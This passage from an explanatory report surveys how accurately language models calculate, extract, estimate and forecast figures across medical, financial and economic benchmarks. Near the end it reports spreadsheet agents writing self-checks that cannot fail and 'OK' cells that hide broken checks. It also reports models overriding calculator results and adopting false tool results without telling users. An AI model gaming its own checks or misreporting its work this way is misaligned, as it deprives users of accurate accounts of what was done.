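Where the source gave no amounts, the rate was already close to 100% and fell slightly after the extra training. The whole increase came from texts that contained amounts. The version with calculations seems to have become worse at sticking to the figures in the text, not at holding back when there were none.

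The study better supports a more modest point, that calculating correctly and not inventing figures are separate skills. On 50 financial calculations, the original model got none within 1% of the right answer, yet it almost never invented an amount in a summary. A version trained only on calculations got 32% of them within 1%. Li and Liu don't report how often that version invents amounts, so they haven't shown a model getting better at calculating while becoming more likely to invent figures. Still, the original model's results show that a model can avoid inventing figures without being able to calculate well, so a good score on a calculation test is no evidence that a model will leave a missing figure blank.

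It is unclear how far this applies to other models. Li and Liu note that a different set of examples would produce different stock figures. A larger model might invent fewer amounts, or more plausible ones. Anyone offered a specialist finance model can run a small version of the test by asking it to summarize a dozen passages that contain no amounts, then checking whether dollar figures appear in the summaries and whether the same ones recur.

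### Calculating from patient notes

Doctors use standard calculators to turn a patient's measurements and history into a risk score, a lab value or a dose. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024) tests whether language models can do the calculations for 55 of them from a written patient note. Most errors occur because the model doesn't know the formula, takes the wrong values from the note, or gets the arithmetic wrong. In one case, GPT-4 had to calculate a patient's LDL cholesterol, which is total cholesterol minus HDL minus a fifth of the triglycerides. It used the right formula and the right values (215, 10 and 385) but didn't get the correct answer, 128, because it made an arithmetic error.

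The test's answer key contained the same kinds of error. To create it, the test's makers had GPT-4 extract the values from each note and a program apply the formula. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute all 1,047 test answers five times each, with a search engine and a code tool. They kept the new answer when at least four runs agreed, or when three agreed and another was close. They estimate that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or had no valid answer. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves, and agreed with the new answer in 37 and the original in 10.

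One of the wrong answers is for a patient's anion gap, corrected for the protein albumin. The anion gap helps doctors find the cause of excess acid in the blood. The uncorrected gap is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, or 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, and the correction adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin). The note gave no albumin level, but GPT-4 entered the patient's haemoglobin level, 17.1, as the albumin. The result, 30 − 32.75 = −2.75, became the official answer. A model that correctly replied that the note lacked the albumin level would have been marked wrong.

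Of the 887 answers that Ye and colleagues could settle, 66 (7.4%) should have been "not available". One question, for example, asked for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. They argue that tests should give credit for abstaining in such cases. Answer keys matter beyond test scores because developers also use them for training. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original key and another on the corrected key. The copy trained on the corrected key was right on 51.9% of the physicians' 50 cases, compared with 38.4% for the other copy. The keys also differ in many ordinary values, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the "not available" answers alone.

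*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the calculators' code. A misspelling of "liver disease" removed the points for that condition from every patient who had it. The factor for converting a fentanyl patch to an equivalent dose of morphine was 0.13 instead of 2.4, which made the dose about 18 times too small. These errors were in ordinary code, so a figure computed by a program can still be wrong.

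He also tested how much of the difficulty comes from remembering formulas. Adding the calculator's specification to the prompt raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Most of the remaining errors were misread values and imprecise arithmetic. Without the specification, some errors came from mixing up two versions of a formula or taking a value from the wrong hospital admission.

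### How far the medical error rates have fallen

According to Krohn-Grimberghe's survey of published results, GPT-4 scored 50.9% on the original test. Ye and colleagues graded four leading models from February 2026 with the original answer key, and the models scored 62.5–69.4%. With the corrected key, the same answers scored 16 to 23 points higher, or very roughly 80–90%. So mistakes in the original key caused a good part of the apparent error rate.

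In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a corrected version of the test with 1,100 notes. They cite a score of 86.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a code tool, and their own system reached 86.73%. Krohn-Grimberghe gives the highest estimate, 94.7–97.4% for GPT-5.2 with the formula supplied. He ran GPT-5.2 only on the 198 notes that GLM-4.6V had failed. It solved 140 of them, and he assumed it would also solve every note that GLM-4.6V had solved. The upper figure also counts 29 disputed or ambiguous cases as correct.

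On this evidence, the error rate fell from about half in 2024 to between 3% and 14% for models released by early 2026. The comparison is loose because the answer key, prompts and tools also changed. Newer models have since replaced these and probably make fewer mistakes.

In Zhong and colleagues' system, GPT-5.5 looks up each calculator's rules and writes a program for it once, and a small model then extracts the values from each note. The extracted values were right 97.47% of the time, but a calculator needs about six values on average, and one bad value can make the result wrong. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a misread value. In one case, the small model had to count a heart patient's risk factors. The note listed atorvastatin, a drug for treating high cholesterol, but never mentioned the condition itself. The model missed that risk factor and gave a risk score of 4 instead of 5.

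In the other 66 cases, the values were right but the program, or the form of its answer, was wrong. One was a dose conversion from hydrocortisone to dexamethasone, a stronger steroid. The program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word, and applied the factor for the wrong drug. It gave 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, about 19% too low. Someone who didn't know the conversion would see nothing odd in the result. The test has only 20 notes for this calculator, so it is weak evidence of how often models get doses wrong in general.

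### Leaving things out

Strong models seem to rarely invent facts when they answer questions about a patient's records. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions about 68 patients, most of whom had hundreds of notes. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers were faithful to the records. That figure covers facts of all kinds, not just numbers. But even the best setup, which used Claude Opus 4.7, included only 78% of the facts that physicians had approved as part of the answer.

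Omitting a number can do as much harm as inventing one. If a model reports a kidney test from March but misses the worse result from June, it misleads the doctor even though the figure it gives is correct. Checking that figure against its source would not reveal the omission, so the doctor would have to check whether a later result exists.

### Taking results from research papers

A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many studies to estimate an effect more precisely. Extracting those results from the papers is slow, so researchers would like models to do it. This is difficult because a paper may report the same outcome for several groups of patients, at several times and by several methods, and the model has to match each number to the right group, time and method.

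Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested two leading models on extracting data from papers in five fields, including medicine, agriculture and civil engineering. The easier requests were for single items such as the sample size, and the hardest were for whole records, which tie each effect size to its variables and statistical method. The models did moderately well on single items but got almost none of the whole records right. They mostly recognised the individual pieces but joined them wrongly. They swapped cause and outcome, attached a number to the wrong variable, or merged several results from a crowded section into one. They did worse when given several papers at once.

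Scores on complete records are low partly because errors in single fields add up. If a model gets each of five fields right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Near-zero accuracy is well below that, which suggests that models also have trouble combining the fields. Many extraction tests report accuracy on single fields, which is a poor guide to whether the complete records are fit for a meta-analysis.

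*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) got much better results by changing the task. The system starts with a researcher-approved plan that defines each result it needs by comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of analysis. The model records what each paper reports, then decides which result, if any, fits the definition. Ordinary programs do the calculations and check that every figure links to a passage in the source. If the paper doesn't make clear which result is the right one, the system leaves the question open and does not combine numbers from different time points.

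With the correct papers supplied, the system achieved an F1 score of 86.29% on complete results. F1 penalises both wrong and missing results. On seven reviews run from start to finish, where early mistakes carry through to the end, it scored 77.01%, almost 10 points above the best system it was compared with. These scores can't be compared directly with Tan and D'Souza's because the models, papers and questions were different. But it makes sense that finding one precisely described result is easier than listing every result in a paper with all its details.

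Models also skip papers. In *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), six open models extracted data from 90 papers on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. With a single direct prompt, each model produced no output for between 4 and 42 of the papers. Splitting the work among several cooperating agents reduced that number or left it unchanged for every model, but it also produced many more empty outputs, up to 34 for one model. Gaps like these are at least visible in a table of results, whereas a number from the wrong time point is averaged in with the others unnoticed.

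Links to the source are of limited help with this. Xie and colleagues distinguish between whether a link leads to a real passage and whether that passage contains the evidence human reviewers had marked. A figure taken from the six-month results when the review needs the twelve-month ones passes the first check, because the number is on the page. To catch the error, the reader has to compare the heading above the number with the question. That is easier if the request named the outcome, group, date and unit, and told the model to leave the entry blank if the paper doesn't give that exact result.

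## Estimating and forecasting quantities

A model has to estimate the default rate of firms like the one in the loan example from related facts, such as the national default rate, because the data are scattered across many lenders' records. It also has to forecast next year's sales from related facts, such as this year's sales.

The owner can't look up either figure when the model gives it. Collecting data to check the default rate may cost more than the answer is worth, and by the time the actual sales are known, the owner will have signed the loan. The owner would also learn little from one sales result, because a forecast of $630,000 may have been reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, even if sales came to $580,000. Judging a forecaster takes many figures, so the owner has to rely on tests of similar ones. Such tests are hard to build because the tester needs answers that the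 model could not have seen.

### What a model's estimate is worth

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used questions whose answers were statistics that probably nobody had published, calculated from three large datasets on job postings, company finances and Americans' health. Most of the questions restricted the data by one to three randomly chosen conditions. One question is about the average funding raised by non-tech companies outside the US with more than ten employees. Each set of conditions had to change the average by at least 5%, so that the average for the whole dataset would not work as an answer.

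The models answered each of 178 such questions with a probability distribution, for example a bell curve centred on $80,000. Renda and colleagues took the centre as the model's estimate and compared its error with that of an estimate based on five records drawn at random from the same group. Most models did no better on average error than the five-record estimate, and some did significantly worse. The models included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, all since superseded.

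An average of five records is imprecise. The typical error of a sample average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual values and n is the number of records. Suppose firms comparable to the owner's have average sales of $600,000 with a standard deviation of $200,000. The typical error is then about $89,000 with five firms, $45,000 with 20 and $20,000 with 100. An estimate as accurate as a five-firm average can distinguish a corner shop from a supermarket, but it can't show whether the owner's sales of $612,000 are above average.

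Five records are even less informative about a rare event. If 4% of similar firms default, the chance that a sample of five contains no default is 0.96⁵, or 82%. A sample with no defaults gives an estimated rate of 0%, and any other sample gives 20% or more. The baseline in the study assumes at the start that every rate is equally likely, so after no defaults in five it would estimate (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14%. That is far above the true 4%, so beating the baseline on a rare event is little evidence of skill.

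The usefulness of an estimate also depended heavily on the subject. The table shows how often o4-mini's estimates were closer to the truth than those from a sample of each size.

| Records in the sample | Job postings | Company finances | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.0% | 50.8% | 74.3% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 50.8% | 59.5% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| 30 | 8.7% | 50.8% | 37.8% |

By this measure, o4-mini's health estimates were worth between 10 and 20 records, and its job estimates were worth fewer than five. The company column barely changes, probably because a few huge funding rounds dominate the averages and a sample of 30 still tends to miss them. Renda and colleagues also point out that a model can win most comparisons and still have the larger average error, because its errors are larger in the comparisons it loses.

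All the models tended to overestimate. Changing the prompt, the reasoning effort or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference. Adding data helped. Combining o4-mini's distribution with five real records gave a better estimate than the five records alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

Suppose the model estimates average sales per firm at $700,000, and its stated uncertainty implies that this estimate is as informative as data from five firms. A trade association then supplies data from five real firms, which average $560,000. The two figures deserve equal weight, so the combined estimate is $630,000, and the typical error falls from $89,000 to $63,000. This assumes that the model's stated uncertainty is about right, which is a separate question from whether its estimate is accurate.

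### Why tests on past data mislead

Testing a model's forecasts on past years can be misleading, because a model whose training text covers those years may simply remember what happened. *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria e Castro and Leibovici, 2024) tested Google's PaLM this way, asking it to "forecast" inflation for 2019–2023. PaLM's errors were smaller than those of a leading survey of professional forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons.

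*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows that this is a serious possibility. Models recall economic series unevenly, as the Federal Reserve's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet found, but sometimes exactly. For dates before its October 2023 cutoff, GPT-4o could give some closing levels of the S&P 500 share index exactly, and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore anything after 2010 did not make it forget later data. The researchers gave it this instruction and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, which it does about half the time. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of quarters between then and its real cutoff. For quarters after the cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. With at most about eight such quarters, that is not clearly different from guessing, though it is clearly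 below 98%.

Their theoretical argument is more general. A tester wants to know what a model would forecast if it had been trained only on text from before the forecast date, but the model being tested was also trained on later text. A correct answer could come from skill or from memory, and the tester can't tell which from the output. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorized the outcome but be imitating a forecaster who didn't know it. Some researchers have trained models only on text from before a set date, but testing those models does not test the commercial model that someone plans to use.

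Hiding names and dates is also unreliable. The researchers removed names, numbers, places and dates from the transcript of a company's call with investors and gave it to GPT-4o. The model correctly identified both the company, the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and the period, the first quarter of 2018, from phrases about delayed shipments and design centres.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, 2025) measured how much memory contributes to a model's forecasts. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether its shares rose or fell that day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. They then asked it to judge from news headlines whether shares would rise. Its judgments predicted the next day's returns better for companies and dates where it was more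 likely to commit to an answer without any news. A one-standard-deviation increase in that likelihood strengthened the relation between judgments and returns by about a third. In 2024, after the model's training cutoff, this extra accuracy disappeared.

A good record on past data is weak evidence that a model can forecast. The safer test is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist.

### Inflation forecasts made in real time

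In *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo for inflation forecasts every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025. Each request covered US consumer price inflation in the current month and each of the next 12. The model had no web access. For comparison, they later asked it to simulate forecasts made on each day from January 2019 to April 2024, and told it to use only what was known on that day.

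The baseline was the Cleveland Fed's daily estimate of inflation for the current month. The table compares the two only on current-month inflation, using monthly averages of the forecasts. It gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, converted from the paper's squared errors, and the share of months in which each source got the direction of change wrong.

| Months forecast | GPT-4 Turbo error | Cleveland Fed error | GPT-4 Turbo wrong direction | Cleveland Fed wrong direction |
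|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, January 2019 to April 2023 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| Simulated, May 2023 to April 2024 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
| Live, May 2024 to June 2025 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

GPT-4 Turbo's error grew from 1.5 times the Cleveland Fed's in the simulated forecasts to 2.7 times in the live ones. Its absolute error fell, but inflation was much more stable by then and therefore easier to forecast. The deterioration relative to the Fed began in May 2023, while the forecasts were still simulated. OpenAI has given both April and December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so the likely reason is that its training data no longer included the answers.

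At longer horizons, the live forecasts were stale. They started from about the same level and followed nearly the same path no matter when the researchers asked, so a year of new inflation figures hardly changed the twelve-month-ahead forecast.

A model can appear to forecast well because it has memorized the outcome. In one group of simulated forecasts, made as if in May 2021, the model put inflation in May 2022 at 8.6% in 17.5% of its answers. The actual rate was 8.53%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and hardly anyone would have predicted 8.6%.

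Alam and colleagues also asked the model for its sources. It listed reasonable ones, such as official price data, but the sources it named had no significant relation to its forecasts. Their live prompt included the example "Jan2024: 3.2%" to show the format, and they can't rule out that the model used this as a hint about the level of inflation.

### Forecasts with web search

Forecasting is much harder for a model without web access, which has to predict 2025 from what it learned in 2023. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with web search. Its live test, LiveMacroEval, covers 16 US indicators, including inflation, economic growth, employment and house sales. The models gave new estimates every hour until each official release, for releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

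The models began forecasting each month's inflation in the last week of that month, so for March they had from the end of March until the release on 10 April. Economists call this nowcasting. It lies between estimating and forecasting, because the month is over or nearly over but nobody has published the figure.

The main baseline was the median forecast of the economists whom Bloomberg surveys. Zhao and colleagues weight the indicators by how strongly surprises in each have moved US share prices, and calculate

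score = (E_c − E_m) / (E_c + E_m).

E_m is the total squared error from using the model's figures to predict how share prices move around each release, and E_c is the same error using the economists' figures. A score of zero means the model and the economists tie, and a negative score means the model does worse.

GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie with the economists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−0.029) and Qwen3-235B (−0.028) scored slightly below zero. Qwen3-80B scored −0.122, about the same as a simple statistical extrapolation of each series (−0.118). Share prices also move for other reasons, so even perfect figures would score below 1. A model that stays close to the economists will score close to zero whether or not it has any skill of its own.

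The models did best on some manufacturing and housing figures, and worst on consumer prices and retail sales. The economists' inflation forecasts were within 0.1 percentage points of the published rate in four months out of five, which left the models little room to improve on them. All the models did badly when a series suddenly changed direction. The table gives the three clearest cases, as percentage changes from the previous month.

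| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Economists' median | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

Even with web search, models sometimes gave outdated figures. Qwen3-235B's unemployment figure stayed at 3.9% for two months while the actual rate was 4.3–4.4%. Qwen3-80B's March inflation figure stayed between 2.6% and 2.7% while an energy shock raised the actual rate to 3.3%.

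Zhao and colleagues collected short explanations from GPT-5, recomputed 652 calculations in them, and found that the arithmetic was right in 93.4%. But when an explanation contained both a calculation and a forecast, the forecast differed from the calculated value 69.5% of the time, often because the model had adjusted that value by judgment.

In one of their examples, the model started from US output of $24,066 billion in the first quarter, applied growth of 1.3% to get $24,379 billion, then said it would "shave modestly" to $24,050 billion because of mixed signals. The multiplication is correct, so checking it alone would not reveal the two errors. First, 1.3% is an annual rate. One quarter's growth at that pace is about 0.3%, which gives roughly $24,144 billion. Second, the adjustment took the forecast below the starting level, which means a shrinking economy rather than slower growth.

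A later trial, in July and August 2026, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a team of agents using the same model, in which one did the research and another checked it. The single agent scored −0.080 and the team 0.020. The team's forecasts stayed closer to the economists', and when they differed, the team got the direction right 54% of the time, against 38% for the single agent. Two months of releases are not much evidence, but the result suggests that a model should not move far from an established forecast without good reason.

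### Why the two live tests differ

The San Francisco Fed's results look much worse for language models than LiveMacroEval's, but the tasks were different. The San Francisco Fed had GPT-4 Turbo forecast up to a year ahead from old training text. The newer models in LiveMacroEval estimated figures for a month that was almost over, and could look up much of the data published since their training. In both tests, the Cleveland Fed did better than the language models on consumer price inflation, the only indicator the tests share.

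It is hard to say how much of the remaining difference comes from search and how much from better models. Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the top ten search results, which made its forecasts move more but not necessarily closer to the truth. So access to news alone was probably not enough, and the newer models may be better at using it.

If the model can search, LiveMacroEval is the more relevant of the two tests for a question the firm's owner might ask, such as "What will last month's inflation figure be?" Neither test supports much confidence in a forecast of the firm's sales a year from now, because no panel of economists forecasts those sales and no related statistics come out each month for the model to find.

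### False memories and forecasts

A forecast usually starts from an earlier value, so an error in that value can spoil it. If a model recalls this year's loan rate as 7.2% when it is 8.2%, its forecast for next year starts one percentage point too low. If it recalls no rate, it may at least give a cautious answer or look the rate up.

In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) looked for this pattern in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 1,300 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket that closed in 2023 or 2024, and 1,350 that were still open and due to close in September 2026 or later. They asked each model for the outcomes of the closed questions and told it to say so if it did not remember. For each question, they found the ten closed questions with the most similar wording and checked how well the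 model had recalled those.

Forecast error was the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. It averaged about 0.10 on the closed questions. The baseline was a neighbouring question on which the model recalled the right outcome but got some details wrong. Replacing one of ten such neighbours with one on which it recalled the wrong outcome was associated with an error about 0.020 higher, compared with only 0.007 higher for one it did not recall at all. Recalling both the outcome and the details correctly made no detectable difference from the baseline.

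The paper calls the damaging cases "confidently wrong", but the models were confident only in claiming to remember the outcome. The probabilities they gave were less extreme than when they remembered correctly. The uncertainty ranges for the two effects also overlap slightly, so the gap between false memory and no memory is less certain than it looks from the averages.

A bigger weakness is that the forecasts in the study's main regression may themselves be partly memorised. According to the appendix, that regression measures errors on the closed questions, whose outcomes came before or around the models' cutoffs. The open questions had no outcomes yet, so the researchers measured how far the forecasts were from the market price instead. Models with better recall of similar questions were somewhat closer to the price, but the relation was not significant under another standard measure of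 error.

The study is also observational, so thin coverage of a subject in training text could cause both false memories and poor forecasts, without either causing the other. Still, the pattern fits Qwen3-235B's unemployment figure, which stayed at an outdated level even though the model could have looked up the current one. Whatever the cause, giving a model the latest figures and asking it to start from them is a simple precaution.

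### Skill at yes-or-no questions

Most research on forecasting with language models uses yes-or-no questions because they are easy to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, which averages the same squared error over many questions, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09 on that question, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without web search on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that closed after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Assigning every question the overall share of yes outcomes as its probability would have scored about 0.216, so the models extracted some information from the questions, but not much. A newer version of Claude Opus did slightly worse than an older one.

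The paper treats these questions as unseen by all four models, but it lists cutoffs after June 2025 for three of them, one as late as January 2026. Only Claude Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, had a clean test, and it scored best. The Claude models also did no better on questions that closed before 2025. This suggests that memory helps less with miscellaneous betting questions than with widely published economic series.

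Li and colleagues did not compare the models with people, but they cite 2025 results from ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting questions, in which expert forecasters beat the leading models of the time. Search helps models, and an earlier system that used it came close to the accuracy of a crowd of human forecasters. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the 2025 result does not show whether experts are still ahead at the end of 2026.

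A model could match the experts on such questions and still be poor at estimating quantities. Suppose two models forecast sales as bell curves, one with a mean of $626,000 and a standard deviation of $50,000, the other with a mean of $705,000 and a standard deviation of $200,000. Both forecasts imply a 70% chance that sales will exceed $600,000, so they get the same Brier score on that question whatever happens. But their central forecasts differ by $79,000, and an owner who borrowed based on the higher one could struggle to repay the loan.

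In LiveMacroEval, a model that did better at predicting direction could still do worse overall. One score measures only whether a model's figures pointed to the right direction for share prices, with 0.5 equal to a coin flip. Qwen3-80B scored 0.567 on this measure but had the worst overall score of the four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.430 but did much better overall. Claude's forecasts could also be far off in size. It forecast economic growth of 4.24% for the last quarter of 2025, while the economists' median was 2.8% and the published figure was 1.4%.

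## Giving look-ups and arithmetic to tools

A language model can write a request to another program, such as a search engine or a calculator, instead of recalling an interest rate or working out a loan payment itself. The result becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and the model writes its answer from there. Developers call such programs tools, and call a model that uses them over many steps an agent.

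| Tool | What speaks for it | What the model still has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | It covers almost any public figure, including recent ones | Which page to trust, and which figure on it |
| Query to a trusted database | Each value has a known origin, date and unit | Which entry to request |
| Calculator or code | The arithmetic is exact, and anyone can rerun it | The formula and its inputs |
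| Spreadsheet with live formulas | The user can see each step and change an input | The formulas, the inputs and how they fit together |
| Store of sourced figures | The model can only copy, so it can't invent digits | Which figure to copy, and what to say about it |

### Search engines and databases

In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked models 500 questions about company figures, such as a firm's inventories at the end of a given year. Each model answered once with web search alone and once with both web search and a database. The table gives the share of correct answers with extended reasoning on.

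| | Web search only | Web search and database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |

The comparison favours the database, because the questions and correct answers came from it, and both researchers work for the company that runs it. Claude scored 19.8%, but it gave up on 55% of the questions rather than giving a wrong figure. Its search tool also returned only short extracts, whereas the other two models could open whole documents.

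Even with the database, about one answer in ten was wrong. Of Claude's 46 errors, 29 involved the wrong period. For example, the database labels the financial year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, but Claude asked for 2023 and got a real figure for the wrong year. Kim and Huang think explaining the labels in the tool's description could prevent most of these errors.

Specialist tools made less difference to open-ended research. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 220 questions from investment analysts and scored each answer against an expert checklist averaging 52 items. Claude Opus 4.8 met 33.0% of the items with web search alone and 45.0% with six tools, which included company filings, share prices and a calculator. GPT-5.5's score rose from 20.7% to 43.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score stayed at about 30%, perhaps because its answers were only about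 half as long as the others'. A system built by the researchers' own company scored highest, at 56.0%.

Search does not stop a model from relying on memory either. About a quarter of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that had not come up in its searches. Those attempts failed more often than the rest, partly because some sites blocked access and the model had made up addresses.

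### The loan payment in code

A calculator is enough for a single sum, while code can carry out a whole calculation. For the firm's loan, the model could write this program in Python, a common programming language:

```
loan = 240000
annual_rate = 0.072
months = 120
r = annual_rate / 12
payment = loan * r / (1 - (1 + r) ** -months)
print(payment)
```

The interpreter, the program that runs the code, calculates the payment with the standard loan formula. With r at 0.006, the top of the fraction is 1,440 and the bottom is about 0.5122, which gives a payment of about $2,811. The interpreter does not miscopy digits, and rerunning the program gives the same result.

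The code guarantees only the arithmetic. It would run just as smoothly on other assumptions, some of them wrong for this loan:

| What the program assumes | Monthly payment |
|---|---|
| 7.2% a year, compounded monthly | $2,811 |
| 8.2% a year, compounded monthly | $2,937 |
| 7.2% a year, compounded twice a year | $2,798 |
| 7.2% a year, charged on the full $240,000 for all ten years | $3,440 |
| 7.2% a month | $17,284 |

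The owner would notice that the last payment is absurd, but the other four look reasonable. If interest compounds twice a year, as it does on fixed-rate mortgages in Canada, the monthly rate is (1 + 0.036)^(1/6) − 1, or about 0.591%. The owner can find out which line applies only from the lender's terms. Ni describes using code as the emerging consensus for calculations that must be reliable, but adds that it moves the remaining difficulties elsewhere rather than removing them.

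### How much code improves accuracy

Code helps most when the calculation is the hard part. *BeyondBench* (2025) tested nine models with different tools. On one group of tasks, average accuracy was 84.2% without tools, 96.4% with a calculator and 97.2% with code, while web search left it almost unchanged at 84.4%. *MathConstraint* (2026) used 329 puzzles that require finding an arrangement to satisfy a list of conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 18.5% of them unaided and 70.5% with Python, which can search through the possibilities.

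The gain from tools can also be close to zero. *EngTrace* (2025) offered Python to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini on 450 engineering problems. Claude used it on two thirds of them, but neither model's scores moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude was already near the top of the scale, so it had little room to improve. The models could choose when to use Python, so the test doesn't show how they would score if they had to use it.

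Some models get worse when given a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave a small Llama 3.2 model a calculator for word problems with large numbers. The model solved 10 problems it had previously missed, but got 219 wrong that it had solved without the calculator. Stronger models can also mishandle tools. In the medical calculations in *Medmarks* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and some other high-scoring models skipped the calculator or replaced its result with their own.

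### Accepting wrong results

Models also make the opposite mistake of trusting a tool when its result is wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered what tools returned to 14 models and counted how often the false result reached the final answer. In the search test of 418 factual questions, they replaced the correct answer with one that was out of date or easy to confuse with it. For example, they might replace the current German chancellor with a former one. In the code test of 300 arithmetic problems, they changed the printed result by 1% to 100% and sometimes reversed its sign.

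| | Wrong result adopted, all questions | Wrong result adopted, questions the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Trusting a search result over memory is often reasonable, because the fact may have changed since training. But models also gave up correct answers about facts that can't change, such as which animal first orbited the Earth. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the false search results.

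The 35.5% suggests that a model may accept an implausible result when its own program contains a mistake. It is not an error rate for ordinary code, because a real interpreter does not falsify its output. Only 4.2% of the answers that passed on a false result warned the user. Yet two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning in about nine out of ten cases where they adopted a false code result.

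Telling models to check conflicting results with further tool calls helped a little. Across six models, the share of false results they adopted fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, and the models were no less accurate when the tools were right. The firm's owner can do more by opening the page that gives the rate, checking its date, and comparing the payment in the model's answer with the number the program printed.

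### Spreadsheets with live formulas

A live formula takes its inputs from other cells. If the interest rate has its own cell, the owner can change it and see the new payment at once. If a model pastes in 2,811 as a fixed number instead, the sheet looks the same, but the payment won't update when the rate changes.

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (2026), Poeltl, Yen and colleagues had more than 20 agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable workbook for 16% of the tasks, judged on layout and ease of checking as well as correct numbers. On numbers alone, the highest score was 59% for tasks of medium difficulty or above. A task counted as correct only if every answer was right, and one task had 130 answers, so the share of individual figures that were wrong would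 have been far below 41%.

The researchers sorted the attempts with wrong numbers by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while a credit line went unused |
| Technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments when there were 46 |
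| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

One misreading was to charge simple interest when the instructions asked for the Canadian compound method, a mistake much like the one in the $3,440 payment above. Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the failures among the Claude and GPT agents. The stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building the spreadsheet than the weaker ones, but they misread instructions about as often.

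The agents' own checks were often worthless. One agent set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which an average always does. Dozens of workbooks had a summary cell that could show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it were broken. The owner would learn more by comparing the sheet's payment with the lender's quote.

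### A store of figures that the model can only copy

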